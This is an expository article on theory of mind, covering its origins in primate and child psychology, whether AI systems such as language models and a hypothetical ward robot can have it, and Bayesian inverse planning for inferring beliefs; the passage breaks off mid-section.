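# Theory of mind in AI systems and trust in human-AI teams

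## Theory of mind, mental models and human-AI teams

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to predict and respond to what others do. People rely on it constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver slows down when a pedestrian steps off the kerb while looking at a phone, because the pedestrian probably does not know the car is coming. Psychologists have studied the capacity since the late 1970s, first in chimpanzees and then much more extensively in young children.

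Researchers in artificial intelligence have since taken up the idea, because AI systems increasingly do jobs that require them to fit their actions around a person's. A robot that fetches supplies for a nurse does better if it can work out what the nurse knows and what she is about to do. The nurse needs some idea of what the robot will do and has to decide how far to trust it. Trust is the willingness to depend on another under uncertainty, with something at stake.

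### A question about a chimpanzee

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper by the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They said an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and ...". They called this system of inferences a theory because beliefs and purposes can't be observed directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. A chimpanzee or a person can have a theory in this sense without being able to write it down.

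Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that hung too high, lay too far outside the bars or sat behind a box. The trainer paused each tape, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which a box was weighed down with cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff's explanation was that she thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to reach them.

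However, a chimpanzee who understands boxes and bananas can pick the right photograph because she knows how to get bananas down, without considering what the man knows. Premack and Woodruff saw that their first experiment could not rule this out, so they tried changing the actor. In one test, they had a woman and a four-year-old girl face the same six tasks to see whether Sarah would expect different things of them. She picked the correct solution five times out of six for each. Since children of about that age can do all six tasks, this result did not distinguish between the explanations either. Twenty years later, in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) judged that work on apes had still made no substantial progress, unlike the research on children.

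One problem is that the man on the tape was right about where the bananas were, so an animal that tracks the bananas will choose the same photograph as one that tracks the man's beliefs about them.

### The false-belief task

The solution is to use a false belief, meaning a belief that does not match the facts. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children around a false belief, and it became the classic test of theory of mind. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022) describe the usual version in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True…*. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. Maxi comes back and wants his chocolate, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look. To check that the child has followed the story, the experimenter also asks where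 Maxi put the chocolate in the beginning and where it is now.

The right answer is the blue cupboard. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside what she knows and go by what Maxi has seen. If Maxi instead watches his mother move the chocolate, he will look in the green cupboard, and a child who thinks only about where the chocolate is will still be right without considering what Maxi saw. Listing the possible ways of answering shows what each story can reveal.

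| How the child answers | Maxi was away | Maxi watched |
|---|---|---|
| Names the place where the chocolate is | Green (wrong) | Green (right) |
| Names the place where Maxi first put it | Blue (right) | Blue (wrong) |
| Works out what Maxi saw | Blue (right) | Green (right) |

The test needs a false belief because only the story in which Maxi was away separates the first child from the third. Telling both stories is useful because the second child can pass the false-belief one using only a crude rule about first locations.

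Wimmer and Perner told two such stories to children aged three to nine. According to their paper's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the child had lost track of where the object started in only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds' errors.

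In the next part of the stories, the protagonist wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to send a rival to the wrong place. Because he was mistaken about the location himself, he would send the friend to the empty place and the rival to the real one. Children who had answered the first question correctly also worked this out 85% of the time. Their success here is harder to explain by a crude rule, because the child has to combine what the protagonist believes with what he intends.

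Three-year-olds generally pass the version of the story in which Maxi watches the move. But many children who have just begun to pass the false-belief task start to fail this version, answering that Maxi will go to the old cupboard. Schidelko and colleagues tested 88 children aged three to six, and of the 50 who got both false-belief stories right, 27 missed at least one true-belief story. These children may not understand belief yet and may have been relying on a simpler strategy. Schidelko and colleagues think instead that the question is so trivial that the children suspect a trick. To test this, they asked an equally trivial question about a signpost, which does not involve anyone's beliefs, and 82 of 87 children answered correctly. That favours their explanation, though a crude rule that children apply only to people would produce the same pattern.

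Children can also fail the task for reasons other than not understanding belief. As Bloom and German (2000) point out, a child has to follow two characters, realise that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations. A three-year-old may understand belief but lose track of one of these. When experimenters record only spontaneous reactions, fifteen-month-olds seem to expect a person to act on a false belief, yet three-year-olds get the spoken version wrong. Airenti (2015) discusses this puzzle in *Theory of mind* and argues that the two tests pose different problems. Whether or not this is right, a single pass or fail is weaker evidence about a mind than it first appears, because there are usually other ways to get the same score.

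### Beliefs about beliefs, and how people work them out

A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as Maxi's belief about the chocolate or Ana's belief that a dinner is on Friday. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's belief, such as Ben's belief that Ana thinks the dinner is on Friday. Either kind can be false while the other is true. Suppose the host moves the dinner to Saturday and tells Ana and Ben separately. Ben knows the new day but doesn't know that Ana has heard, so he wrongly believes she still thinks the dinner is on Friday and calls to warn her.

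Psychologists test for second-order belief by adding an onlooker. In the Sally-Anne task, a close relative of the Maxi story, Anne moves Sally's marble out of a basket while Sally is away. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* (2022), a paper on AI systems as team members, describes a version in which a third girl, Grace, watches everything. A child who can handle second-order belief will answer that Grace knows Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket. Children seem to develop this ability after they can pass the ordinary task, and those in Perner and Wimmer's *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* (1985), the early study of the subject, were between five and ten. Adults can follow more layers, but Premack and Woodruff remark that people become uncomfortable at about four layers of "she thinks that he knows that".

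There are two classic answers to the old question of how people work out what others think. According to theory-theory, people have a tacit theory of how minds work, including generalisations such as "people look for things where they last saw them", which they apply to the case at hand. According to simulation theory, a person imagines being Maxi, having put the chocolate in the blue cupboard and gone out, notices where she would look, and concludes that he would look there too. Applying a theory gives the wrong answer if the generalisation is bad. Simulation is more likely to fail because the person knows that the chocolate is in the green cupboard and lets that knowledge affect what she imagines.

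Premack and Woodruff considered whether Sarah simply chose what she would do in the man's place, an early form of simulation that they called empathy. If so, it should not matter who the man was. They showed her the same problems with two different actors and offered her photographs of success and of failure. She chose success eight times out of eight for Keith, her favourite trainer, and twice out of eight for a man she did not care for. This result counts against simple empathy as the explanation, although it probably reflects what Sarah wanted to see more than what she expected to happen.

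They also noticed that the two accounts become hard to distinguish when the other party is very different from oneself. To imagine what a three-year-old would do, one must already know what a three-year-old knows, and that knowledge is much like a theory. The same applies to understanding a machine. A nurse can imagine herself in a colleague's position fairly reliably because the colleague is much like her, but she has far less in common with a robot that finds its way with a laser scanner and a stock database.

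### Tools, teams and teammates

In a hospital ward, a nurse and a robot might share the supply work. The robot restocks the cabinets and carries items to bedsides. The nurse decides what patients need, uses the supplies, and puts things away when she has time.

She will soon have a mental model of the robot. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system or partner behaves, used to predict it. It may draw on theory of mind, but it doesn't have to, since people have mental models of many things to which they attribute no mind. Her mental model of the lift may be only that it is slow after lunch. Her model of the robot could also be just a collection of habits she has noticed, or it could include beliefs and aims that she attributes to the robot.

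The nurse and the robot also make up a human-AI team, which is at least one person and one AI system with distinct roles whose actions depend on each other in pursuit of a common goal. The robot restocks the cabinet on its own rounds, which determines what the nurse finds there, and it has to fetch replacements for what she takes out. Both are working to get the right dressing to the patient in time. The trolley the nurse pushes also helps get dressings to patients, but it is not a member of the team, because it has no task to carry out when she lets go of it and nothing she does changes what it will do next.

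*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research written with military work much in mind, uses the word in a similar way. It contrasts teaming with function allocation, an older approach in which designers divide the tasks between person and machine beforehand. With function allocation, it may be enough to ask whether the person relies on the machine when its turn comes. In a team, the members have a good deal of autonomy and none fully controls the others, so their coordination has to emerge from how they interact.

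The committee also distinguishes coordination, the timing and arrangement of joint decisions, from cooperation, which means negotiating goals that differ. Most of the literature on trust and teams assumes that the goal is shared. The committee thinks this assumption should be examined more closely, and cites HAL 9000, the computer that kills crew members in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Goals can also conflict on the ward, where keeping every cabinet full and getting one dressing to one bed immediately are both good for patients, but the robot cannot do both at a busy moment.

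Calling the robot a teammate is still contentious. Human teammates answer to each other for their share of the work and can blame anyone who neglects it. Nobody can sensibly blame the robot if a patient gets the wrong dressing, and a manager who tried would be excusing a person who was responsible. On this objection, "teammate" is an overstatement that makes a product sound like a colleague. *“Collaborating” with AI*, a paper on AI in organisations, has the scare quotes in its title and links the current enthusiasm to media hype. It proposes the more modest term "counterpart" as a way of thinking about the technology.

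*Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary by the German research centre RC Trust of a 2026 paper by ten researchers, separates three questions in this dispute: what a system does, how people experience it and what responsibilities it should have. An answer to one does not settle the others. The definition of a team given above concerns only what the system does, so it is consistent to call the nurse and the robot a team and to hold the robot responsible for nothing. The objection keeps some force, however, because people can see more in a system than its function justifies. The researchers point out that a system that talks naturally and makes unprompted suggestions may lead people to treat it as a social partner, whatever its official role in the organisation.

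### The dressing kit

The nurse puts a dressing kit in cabinet A and leaves the ward. While she is away, the robot moves the kit to cabinet B. She comes back in a hurry and needs the kit.

The robot's stock list correctly places the kit in cabinet B, so a robot that predicted the nurse's movements from the list would expect her to go there, but she will go to A. To predict this, the robot needs a partner model, a representation of what its human partner knows, wants and is about to do. If that model includes the fact that she was off the ward during the move, the robot can predict her mistake and tell her where the kit is, or bring it to her. If she had watched the move, or had checked the stock screen on her way back, the same message would only be a nuisance. In the second case the robot would be in Ben's position, right about the kit and wrong about her. Researchers distinguish between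 literal theory of mind, which is predicting her behaviour correctly, and functional theory of mind, which is doing something useful with that prediction.

*Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* argues for building such models largely because a system that can detect a partner's false or incomplete beliefs can correct them. The paper also argues that a system with a model of its partner can choose what to tell her about itself to help her predict it.

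The nurse also has a model of the robot, which may be incomplete. She may never have considered whether it moves things without being told to or records who was in the room. If she assumes that it always announces a move, she will take its silence to mean that nothing has moved and go to cabinet A with complete confidence. If she assumes that it never does, she will check the screen every time, even when the robot would have told her, and it will save her very little work. Her trust is calibrated if it is high where the robot is dependable and low where it is not, and she is unlikely to achieve this if she misunderstands what the robot does.

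## What it would mean for an AI system to have a theory of mind

The ward robot can predict that the nurse will go to cabinet A. Whether this gives it a theory of mind depends on the definition, and writers on AI use at least five, some much more demanding than others.

### Five meanings, from weakest to strongest

In the weakest sense, an AI system has a theory of mind if it can predict what someone will do. For example, a robot might count a nurse's trips and find that she went to cabinet A on nineteen of the last twenty. It then predicts that she will go there again, but its calculation doesn't include what she believes.

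A system can also answer questions about mental states. If someone asks where the nurse thinks the kit is, it answers "cabinet A". Most theory of mind tests for large language models use questions like this. These models are neural networks trained to predict what comes next in text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. The system doesn't have to act on its answer, and the question may have been in its training data.

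Representing someone else's beliefs separately from the facts is more demanding. A robot that does this has one entry for where a kit is and another for where a nurse thinks it is, and each can change without the other. If someone moves the kit while the nurse is out, the robot updates only the first entry. If a colleague then tells her about the move, it updates only the second.

An engineer can look for such entries in a hand-written program, but a neural network has no labelled entries. Researchers instead train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information off the network's internal activity. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues tried this on two fairly small language models reading false-belief stories. The probes could recover what the character believed and, separately,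 what was true. A network can carry information it never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also shifted the internal activity along the directions the probes had found. This changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind questions, which suggests that the models were using the information.

A system may also choose its actions based on the other's beliefs. The robot does this if it tells the nurse about the move only when she doesn't know about it.

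In the strongest sense, having a theory of mind means understanding minds the way a conscious being does. A nurse who sees a colleague hurrying to the wrong cabinet knows what it is like to be in a hurry and mistaken. By this definition, a system without experiences could not have a theory of mind, however well it did everything else.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models measure the wrong ability. They distinguish two kinds of theory of mind and define a measure for each. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict others' behaviour, and they count answers about beliefs, intentions and emotions as such predictions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behaviour.

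To measure the literal kind, one records the actions a partner takes over T steps, *a*₁ to *a*_T, and the actions the system predicted, *â*₁ to *â*_T, and works out how far apart they are:

literal loss = D( φ(*a*₁, …, *a*_T), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*_T) )

Here φ specifies what to compare. It can leave the actions as they are or translate them into the beliefs or goals behind them. D measures distance, for example as the percentage of wrong predictions.

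The functional measure compares the rewards the system gets, *r*₁ to *r*_T, with those that the best possible response to this particular partner would have earned, *r*\*₁ to *r*\*_T:

functional regret = (*r*\*₁ − *r*₁) + … + (*r*\*_T − *r*_T)

Suppose the nurse loses 60 seconds if she goes to the wrong cabinet and takes two seconds to read a message. A robot that correctly predicts she will go to A but stays silent has a literal loss of zero and a regret of 58 seconds. A robot that sends a message after every move has no regret here, but it wastes two seconds of her time whenever she already knows.

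The gap between predicting well and playing well can be very large. Suppose someone always plays rock in a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. An opponent who soon predicts rock every time, but chooses her own moves at random, will average zero points a round when always playing paper would earn her one. Despite her almost perfect predictions, her regret, the total she misses by not playing the best move, is about a hundred points. Several open-source language models did roughly this when Riemer and colleagues tested them on the game. Choosing at random is the standard game-theoretic solution because no opponent can exploit it, but it ignores how the particular opponent plays.

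We assume that people use what they know about others when deciding what to do, so we would be puzzled if someone said "he'll play rock again" and then played scissors, which loses to rock. This assumption is why a psychologist can ask a child where Maxi will look and learn something about how the child would deal with Maxi. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of a language model. Its prediction and its move are two pieces of text generated in response to different prompts, and nothing guarantees that whatever produced the first will influence the second.

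Van Duijn and colleagues consider three explanations for the gap. The model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but not use it unless prompted, or its representation of the other's beliefs may have no connection to how it selects actions. The second explanation has some support, since models coordinate better when researchers make them predict their partner's move before choosing their own. People also sometimes fail to use what they know, as when someone knows the rules of chess but can't think three moves ahead.

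A system can also act well without making good predictions. The robot might have learned by trial and error that a message is useful after any move made while the nurse was off the ward. Riemer and colleagues would count this as functional theory of mind, because they use the term to describe behaviour and don't require an explicit model of anyone's mind. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, would not, because they define theory of mind as reasoning about unobservable mental states to make sense of what can be observed. They give the example of two people who each open a door for a colleague, one after considering what the colleague wants and the other out of habit. Only the first is using theory of mind, although an observer couldn't tell the difference.

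The difference between following a learned rule and tracking the nurse's beliefs has practical consequences. The robot with the learned rule does as well as one that tracks her beliefs until she checks the stock screen on her way back. She then knows where the kit is, but the robot with the rule still sends her a message. It could learn an exception for the screen, and another for when a colleague tells her. A robot that represents her beliefs can treat both as ways of finding out where the kit is, and can do the same with ways it hasn't encountered before in this setting.

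### What theory of mind is not

A user profile records lasting facts about a person, such as that the nurse works nights and prefers a certain brand of glove. It can help a system predict what she wants. But her belief about where the kit is depends on what she has seen in the last ten minutes, and two nurses with identical profiles will go to different cabinets if only one of them saw the kit being moved.

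Emotion recognition means identifying what someone feels from a face, a voice or a text. A system can detect that the nurse is stressed without identifying where she thinks the kit is. It would need theory of mind to work out that she is stressed because she believes the kit is missing.

Empathy is closer to theory of mind, partly because the word has two meanings. Van Duijn and colleagues separate cognitive empathy, which is understanding another's feelings or situation, from affective empathy, which is responding to them emotionally. Only cognitive empathy overlaps heavily with theory of mind. A successful swindler, for example, knows exactly what his victim believes but feels no distress on her behalf. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that people may experience a reply as caring when the system that produced it feels nothing.

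Having a theory of mind is different from having a mind. Most animals do poorly on tests of theory of mind, yet many of them can plausibly suffer. Conversely, a machine could conceivably be good at working out what people believe without having any experience of its own.

### Four hard cases

Some strange candidates count as having a theory of mind under the weaker meanings of the term. The table leaves out the meaning that involves consciousness because none of the four candidates below gives any reason to suspect it.

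| Case | Predicts behaviour | Answers questions about mental states | Represents beliefs separately from facts | Acts to fit beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of correct answers | Only for listed stories | Only for listed stories | No | No |
| Recommender that predicts clicks | Yes | No | No | Only by luck |
| Chess engine that anticipates replies | Partly | No | No | No, though it wins |
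| Assistant that states your belief and ignores it | Not reliably | Yes | Possibly | No |

A file that listed every published false-belief story with its correct answer would get full marks on all of them. This is a concern for language models because the Maxi story and its answer appear all over the internet, and so probably in the training data. One remedy is to change the story, for example by making the cupboard doors transparent. Maxi can then see the chocolate in the green cupboard and will go there, but the file still gives blue. Ullman tested language models with changes of this kind in 2023.

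A hypothetical table with an entry for every possible story would give the right answer however a story was changed, so right answers alone cannot strictly prove that a system represents beliefs. Nobody could build that table, so success on new stories is still good evidence. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) argues that tests will probably never cover every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. The paper therefore objects to judging systems only by whether their behaviour matches people's, without considering the computation that produces it.

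A recommender that uses only past clicks to predict which videos or articles a user will click on has a theory of mind only in the weakest sense, even if its predictions are extremely accurate. Suppose someone clicks on a headline because she wrongly believes it is true. The recommender records the click and offers her more of the same. It can't distinguish a click that came from a mistake from one that came from interest, so it can get more clicks from her false belief without representing that belief.

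A conventional chess engine anticipates an opponent's replies without modelling her mind. It works out what a strong player would do, whether the opponent is a grandmaster or a beginner. The board is also in full view, so neither player can be mistaken about where the pieces are in the way Maxi is about the chocolate. Van der Meulen and colleagues use chess programs to show that a machine can succeed without theory of mind at a game that some people think depends on it. They also discuss Maia, a program trained on human games to play like people of a given strength. In positions with several sensible moves, Maia predicts the human player's choice about half the time. This is much closer to modelling a person, but Maia has no explicit representation of what the player is thinking.

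If only winning counts, an engine that beats everyone with the same style of play has no regret against anyone, but that isn't evidence about whether it has functional theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues have a check for whether a game requires adapting to the opponent. They take the best response to one partner and measure how much worse it does against another partner than the best response to that partner would. Suppose three rock-paper-scissors opponents each always play a different move. The best response to one of them falls short by zero points a round against that opponent, one against another and two against the third. The average is one, so this game does require adapting. For the engine, the average would be close to zero.

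For anyone who wants to work with an AI assistant, the most important case is an assistant that can report what a person believes but doesn't take that belief into account when it acts. Suppose a host moves a dinner from Friday to Saturday, and Ana's assistant has read the message but Ana hasn't. If someone asks which day Ana has in mind, the assistant correctly answers Friday. It then books her taxi for Saturday without mentioning the change, as though she knew. The assistant has passed a test of literal theory of mind, but Ana will still turn up on the wrong day.

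*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern within a question-and-answer test. On SimpleToM, a 2024 set of short stories, the language model GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of the questions about mental states, but only about 50% of those about what the person would do and about 15% of those about how to judge the person's behaviour. A system that meets one of the five meanings therefore doesn't necessarily meet the weaker ones. It can do well at stating beliefs and badly at predicting behaviour, even though predicting behaviour is the weaker claim about minds.

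### Prediction or real understanding

Language models now pass many of the theory-of-mind tests that psychologists designed for children. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and the models have a theory of mind, or the models don't have one and psychologists need to rethink the tests.

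The lookup table suggests that a test can be good for children but bad for machines, so one can keep using it for children without inferring that a machine that passes has a theory of mind. Children haven't read thousands of worked answers. A large body of research also connects children's scores with other milestones in their social development, and van der Meulen and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for language models.

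Yin and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers who credit AI systems with a theory of mind are describing behavioural prediction, not genuine mental states. They say language models reproduce patterns from an enormous number of examples of people discussing minds, whereas children learn about other perspectives by hiding objects, playing peekaboo and watching how people react. They grant that a system that tracks beliefs and predicts behaviour could have a theory of mind "in a narrow technical sense", but think the human capacity is fundamentally different because it is grounded in embodied experience.

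One argument against attributing theory of mind to current models is that they get their answers by matching patterns. This is an empirical claim that may be true of some systems and false of others, and altered stories and probes can help test it. Another argument is that even a system that tracked beliefs perfectly would lack a real theory of mind because it would have no experience. No test result could support or undermine this second claim.

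Functionalists dispute the second claim. They hold that what makes something a belief is the role it plays, meaning what causes it and what it causes. The robot, for example, has an entry for where the nurse thinks the kit is. The entry appears when she puts the kit in cabinet A, stays the same when the robot moves the kit in her absence, and changes when she reads the stock screen. Together with an entry for what she wants, it leads the robot to expect her at A and to send a message. A functionalist will say that this is all it takes to represent her belief, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon chips.

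Van Duijn and colleagues give a well-known argument that a mind need not be made of neurons. Suppose doctors replace a patient's damaged neurons, a few at a time, with silicon parts that do exactly the same job. It is hard to say which operation would make her mind disappear. They present this as an argument about consciousness, where it is much more contentious than it is for beliefs. A person can accept it for beliefs and remain undecided about experience.

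Yin and colleagues reply that finding structured representations in a network doesn't prove the network is conscious, just as finding neurons that respond to faces doesn't prove that the brain region containing them experiences faces. They are right about consciousness, but the functionalist is concerned with what representations do, and those neurons can help a person recognise faces whether or not the region experiences anything.

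A harder objection for functionalists is John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers are fluent, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. If he is right, a language model that produces "Maxi thinks it is in the blue cupboard" may not be representing anything about Maxi. The objection seems weaker against the ward robot, because its entries change with what its sensors detect and direct it to real cabinets. A defender of Searle can still answer that sensor readings are only more symbols.

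The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance helps to show what each side is committed to. Taking this stance towards a system means attributing beliefs and desires to it because doing so predicts its behaviour well. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. One can say that it will switch on the heating once it finds the room too cold, without assuming it has an inner life. Similarly, there is good reason to say that the robot believes the nurse thinks the kit is in cabinet A if this predicts what the robot will do across many different situations and no simpler description does as well.

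Some people think this is all there is to having a belief, so they have to deny that anything is missing if the robot feels nothing. Yin and colleagues have to deny that successful prediction is enough. They then have to explain what else is required and why the nurse's colleagues have it, since she can't observe their experience either. They could say that her colleagues have bodies and histories like hers, which is a good reason to think her colleagues have experiences. But it doesn't show that her colleagues need those experiences to work out where she will look.

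The functionalist described above has to deny that experience is part of representing a belief. She also has to deny that behaviour settles whether a system represents beliefs, because the impossibly large lookup table would be just as easy to predict from the intentional stance as a system that tracks beliefs, yet it has no internal state that functions as a belief. For her, the answer depends on how the system works inside, which is also what probes are meant to examine.

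### Four misconceptions in AI research

Van der Meulen and colleagues describe four misconceptions they find in AI research, deliberately exaggerating each one. The most topical is that current systems already have a theory of mind. They take the abilities of language models seriously, partly because language also helps children develop theory of mind. But most tests require an outsider's view of a story, and models do much worse when they have to take the perspective of someone in a conversation.

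Human theory of mind draws on many brain regions and covers varied tasks, so it is also a misconception that people have a module for it and that AI systems should have one too. A review of 40 brain studies found two core regions active in theory-of-mind tasks, others active in more than half of them, and many more active in roughly 20 to 40%. A hospital robot, for example, might need to find out what a patient wants, realise that she moved in order to reach something, and notice that she is lying about her medicine. Van der Meulen and colleagues do not object to building a component for one of these tasks, as long as nobody mistakes it for the whole capacity.

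Researchers also go wrong by assuming that every social interaction requires theory of mind. If a colleague asks someone to open a window, he will usually just do it. He wonders about her reasons only when he notices that she is sitting closer to the window than he is. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems similarly use scripts by default and reason about beliefs when a script fails. They cite a program for the negotiation game Coloured Trails that learned from records of human play and did about as well as one that reasoned explicitly about the other player. Reasoning about what the other player thinks one is thinking also has limited value, and in simulations of this game the benefits diminished after three levels of such reasoning.

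Theory of mind is not the same in everyone. People are better at understanding those who resemble them. Autistic people, for example, seem to have less trouble understanding each other than understanding non-autistic people, who also have trouble understanding them. Culture matters too. Children in Iran and China tend to learn that people know different things before they learn that people believe different things, while children in more individualist cultures tend to learn these in the opposite order. An AI system differs from any person more than these people differ from each other, since it has different sensors and doesn't need food or sleep. Its designers therefore can't assume that the methods people use to understand each other will work for it.

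### What a teammate needs

Teamwork requires functional theory of mind, because the robot helps the nurse only if its estimate of her beliefs changes what it does. New situations keep arising on wards, and learned rules are likely to fail in unusual ones, so the robot will usually also need to represent her beliefs separately from the stock list. It doesn't need to consult that representation for every delivery, since a script is enough on most rounds.

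Literal theory of mind can be enough when a person makes all the decisions. Riemer and colleagues accept this for systems that only provide insights, such as one that tells a ward manager which cabinets the staff tend to misremember. They add that people would usually also like a recommendation, and that predictions alone are a poor guide to whether a system is ready to act by itself.

An AI system doesn't need to be conscious to have a theory of mind. Suppose two robots track the nurse's beliefs equally well and send her the same messages at the same times, but only one of them has experiences. She finds the kit equally quickly with either robot, and the regret is the same. If machines can't track beliefs well without being conscious, the robots without experiences would make more mistakes. The nurse could notice those mistakes by watching how often the robots help her, without first settling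 whether they are conscious.

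## How a machine infers beliefs and intentions from behaviour

The ward robot can observe where the nurse walks, what she picks up and what she could have seen, but not what she believes. To build a partner model, it has to infer the beliefs and goals behind her behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) set out a way to do this in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, which they developed to explain how people understand each other.

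### Reasoning backwards from an action

Planning goes from beliefs and goals to actions. A woman who wants coffee and believes the machine is downstairs will go downstairs. In inverse planning, an observer sees her go downstairs and considers which beliefs and goals would have made that sensible. More than one explanation usually fits. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly stops, turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand.

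To weigh the possible explanations, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each combination of belief and goal before the person acted. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that she would act as she did if that combination were true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood to score each explanation, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores. The result is the posterior, the probability of each explanation given what she did.

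The likelihood depends on an assumption that people act roughly rationally, meaning that they tend to choose whatever best serves their goals given what they believe. The softmax rule turns this into numbers:

P(action | belief, goal) = exp(β × value of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

An action's value is how good it would seem to someone with that belief and goal, minus drawbacks such as time and effort. The number β sets how reliably people pick the better option.

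Suppose the nurse wants the dressing kit and knows it is in cabinet B, so going to A first would waste a minute. If β is 3 per minute, she is e³, or about 20, times as likely to go to B first, which leaves a 5% chance that she goes to A. Better actions are exponentially more likely in the sense that a second wasted minute would make A another 20 times less likely relative to B. If β is 1, her chance of going to A rises to 27%, and if β is zero, she chooses at random.

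### The nurse takes a tray

The robot has moved the kit from cabinet A to cabinet B while the nurse was off the ward. She comes back, picks up a dressing tray and walks to cabinet A. She may want the kit and wrongly think it is still there, or she may want gloves, which really are there. She fetches gloves more often than kits, so the robot starts with a prior probability of 0.7 that she wants gloves. However, people usually take a tray when they want a kit but not when they want gloves.

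| Explanation | Prior | Chance of taking the tray | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the kit, thinks it is in A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63 |
| Wants gloves, which are in A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37 |

The tray raises the probability of the false belief from 30% to about 63%. The walk to A makes no difference, because both explanations predict it equally well.

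The answer is very different if the robot assumes that the nurse knows what it knows. A nurse who wants the kit should then go to B, and has only a 5% chance of going to A. The score for wanting the kit becomes 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.012, and the score for wanting gloves is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.133. The probability that she wants the kit falls to about 8%, although her behaviour is the same, because the robot has not allowed for the possibility that she is wrong about where the kit is.

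Westby and Riedl (2022) note in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* that human team members also tend to mistakenly credit others with their own knowledge, and so keep quiet about things that only they know.

If the robot is not sure whether the nurse checked the stock screen on her way back, it can split the 0.3 probability that she wants the kit equally between her being mistaken about where it is and her knowing. After the tray and the walk, the probabilities are about 45% that she wants the kit and is mistaken, 2% that she wants it and knows where it is, and 53% that she wants gloves.

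More behaviour would make it much clearer which of the two explanations in the table is right. Suppose the nurse opens cabinet A, ignores the gloves and closes the door. If the chance of this is 90% for someone looking for the kit and 5% for someone who wants gloves, the probability that she holds the false belief rises from 63% to about 97%. But by then she has already made the wasted trip. To save her the minute, a robot has to act while the probability is still 63%.

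### Do people reason like this?

Baker and colleagues tested the 2009 model on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. Both the people's ratings and the model's predictions depended on what the dot could have done instead. If the dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, people rated the goal just behind the wall as less likely, since the dot could have reached it through the gap. The version of the model that best fitted the ratings allowed the dot to change its goal on the way.

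That model assumed that the dot could see the whole maze, so the model could not represent a false belief. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed this assumption. In its main example, a student looking for lunch sees a Korean food truck, walks past it and looks behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. The model infers the same, because no other combination of belief and desire would justify the detour.

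Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers also built a version that assumed the student always knows the facts. Its estimates of his beliefs had essentially no correlation with people's ratings (−0.02), and its estimates of his desires were also worse, at 0.72. As in the nurse's case, an observer who can't allow for a mistaken belief can also get the goal wrong.

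A much simpler model, which only tracked which truck the student was moving towards, predicted the belief ratings just as well as the full model but did worse on desires. In the second experiment, people used someone's path to work out where three food carts were parked. The researchers had to refit the simpler model from scratch for this task, and its correlation with people's answers was 0.61, against 0.91 for the full model. The second experiment also suggests that a robot that can't see into a cabinet could learn something about its contents by watching a nurse look inside and walk away.

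These results show that people's guesses resemble inverse planning, but not that the guesses are correct, because the students in the animations were triangles on a grid and had no beliefs to check the guesses against.

### I think that you think

The calculation so far includes only the robot's model of the nurse, but real partners model each other. To predict how the nurse will interpret its silence after a move, the robot has to represent what she believes about its announcements.

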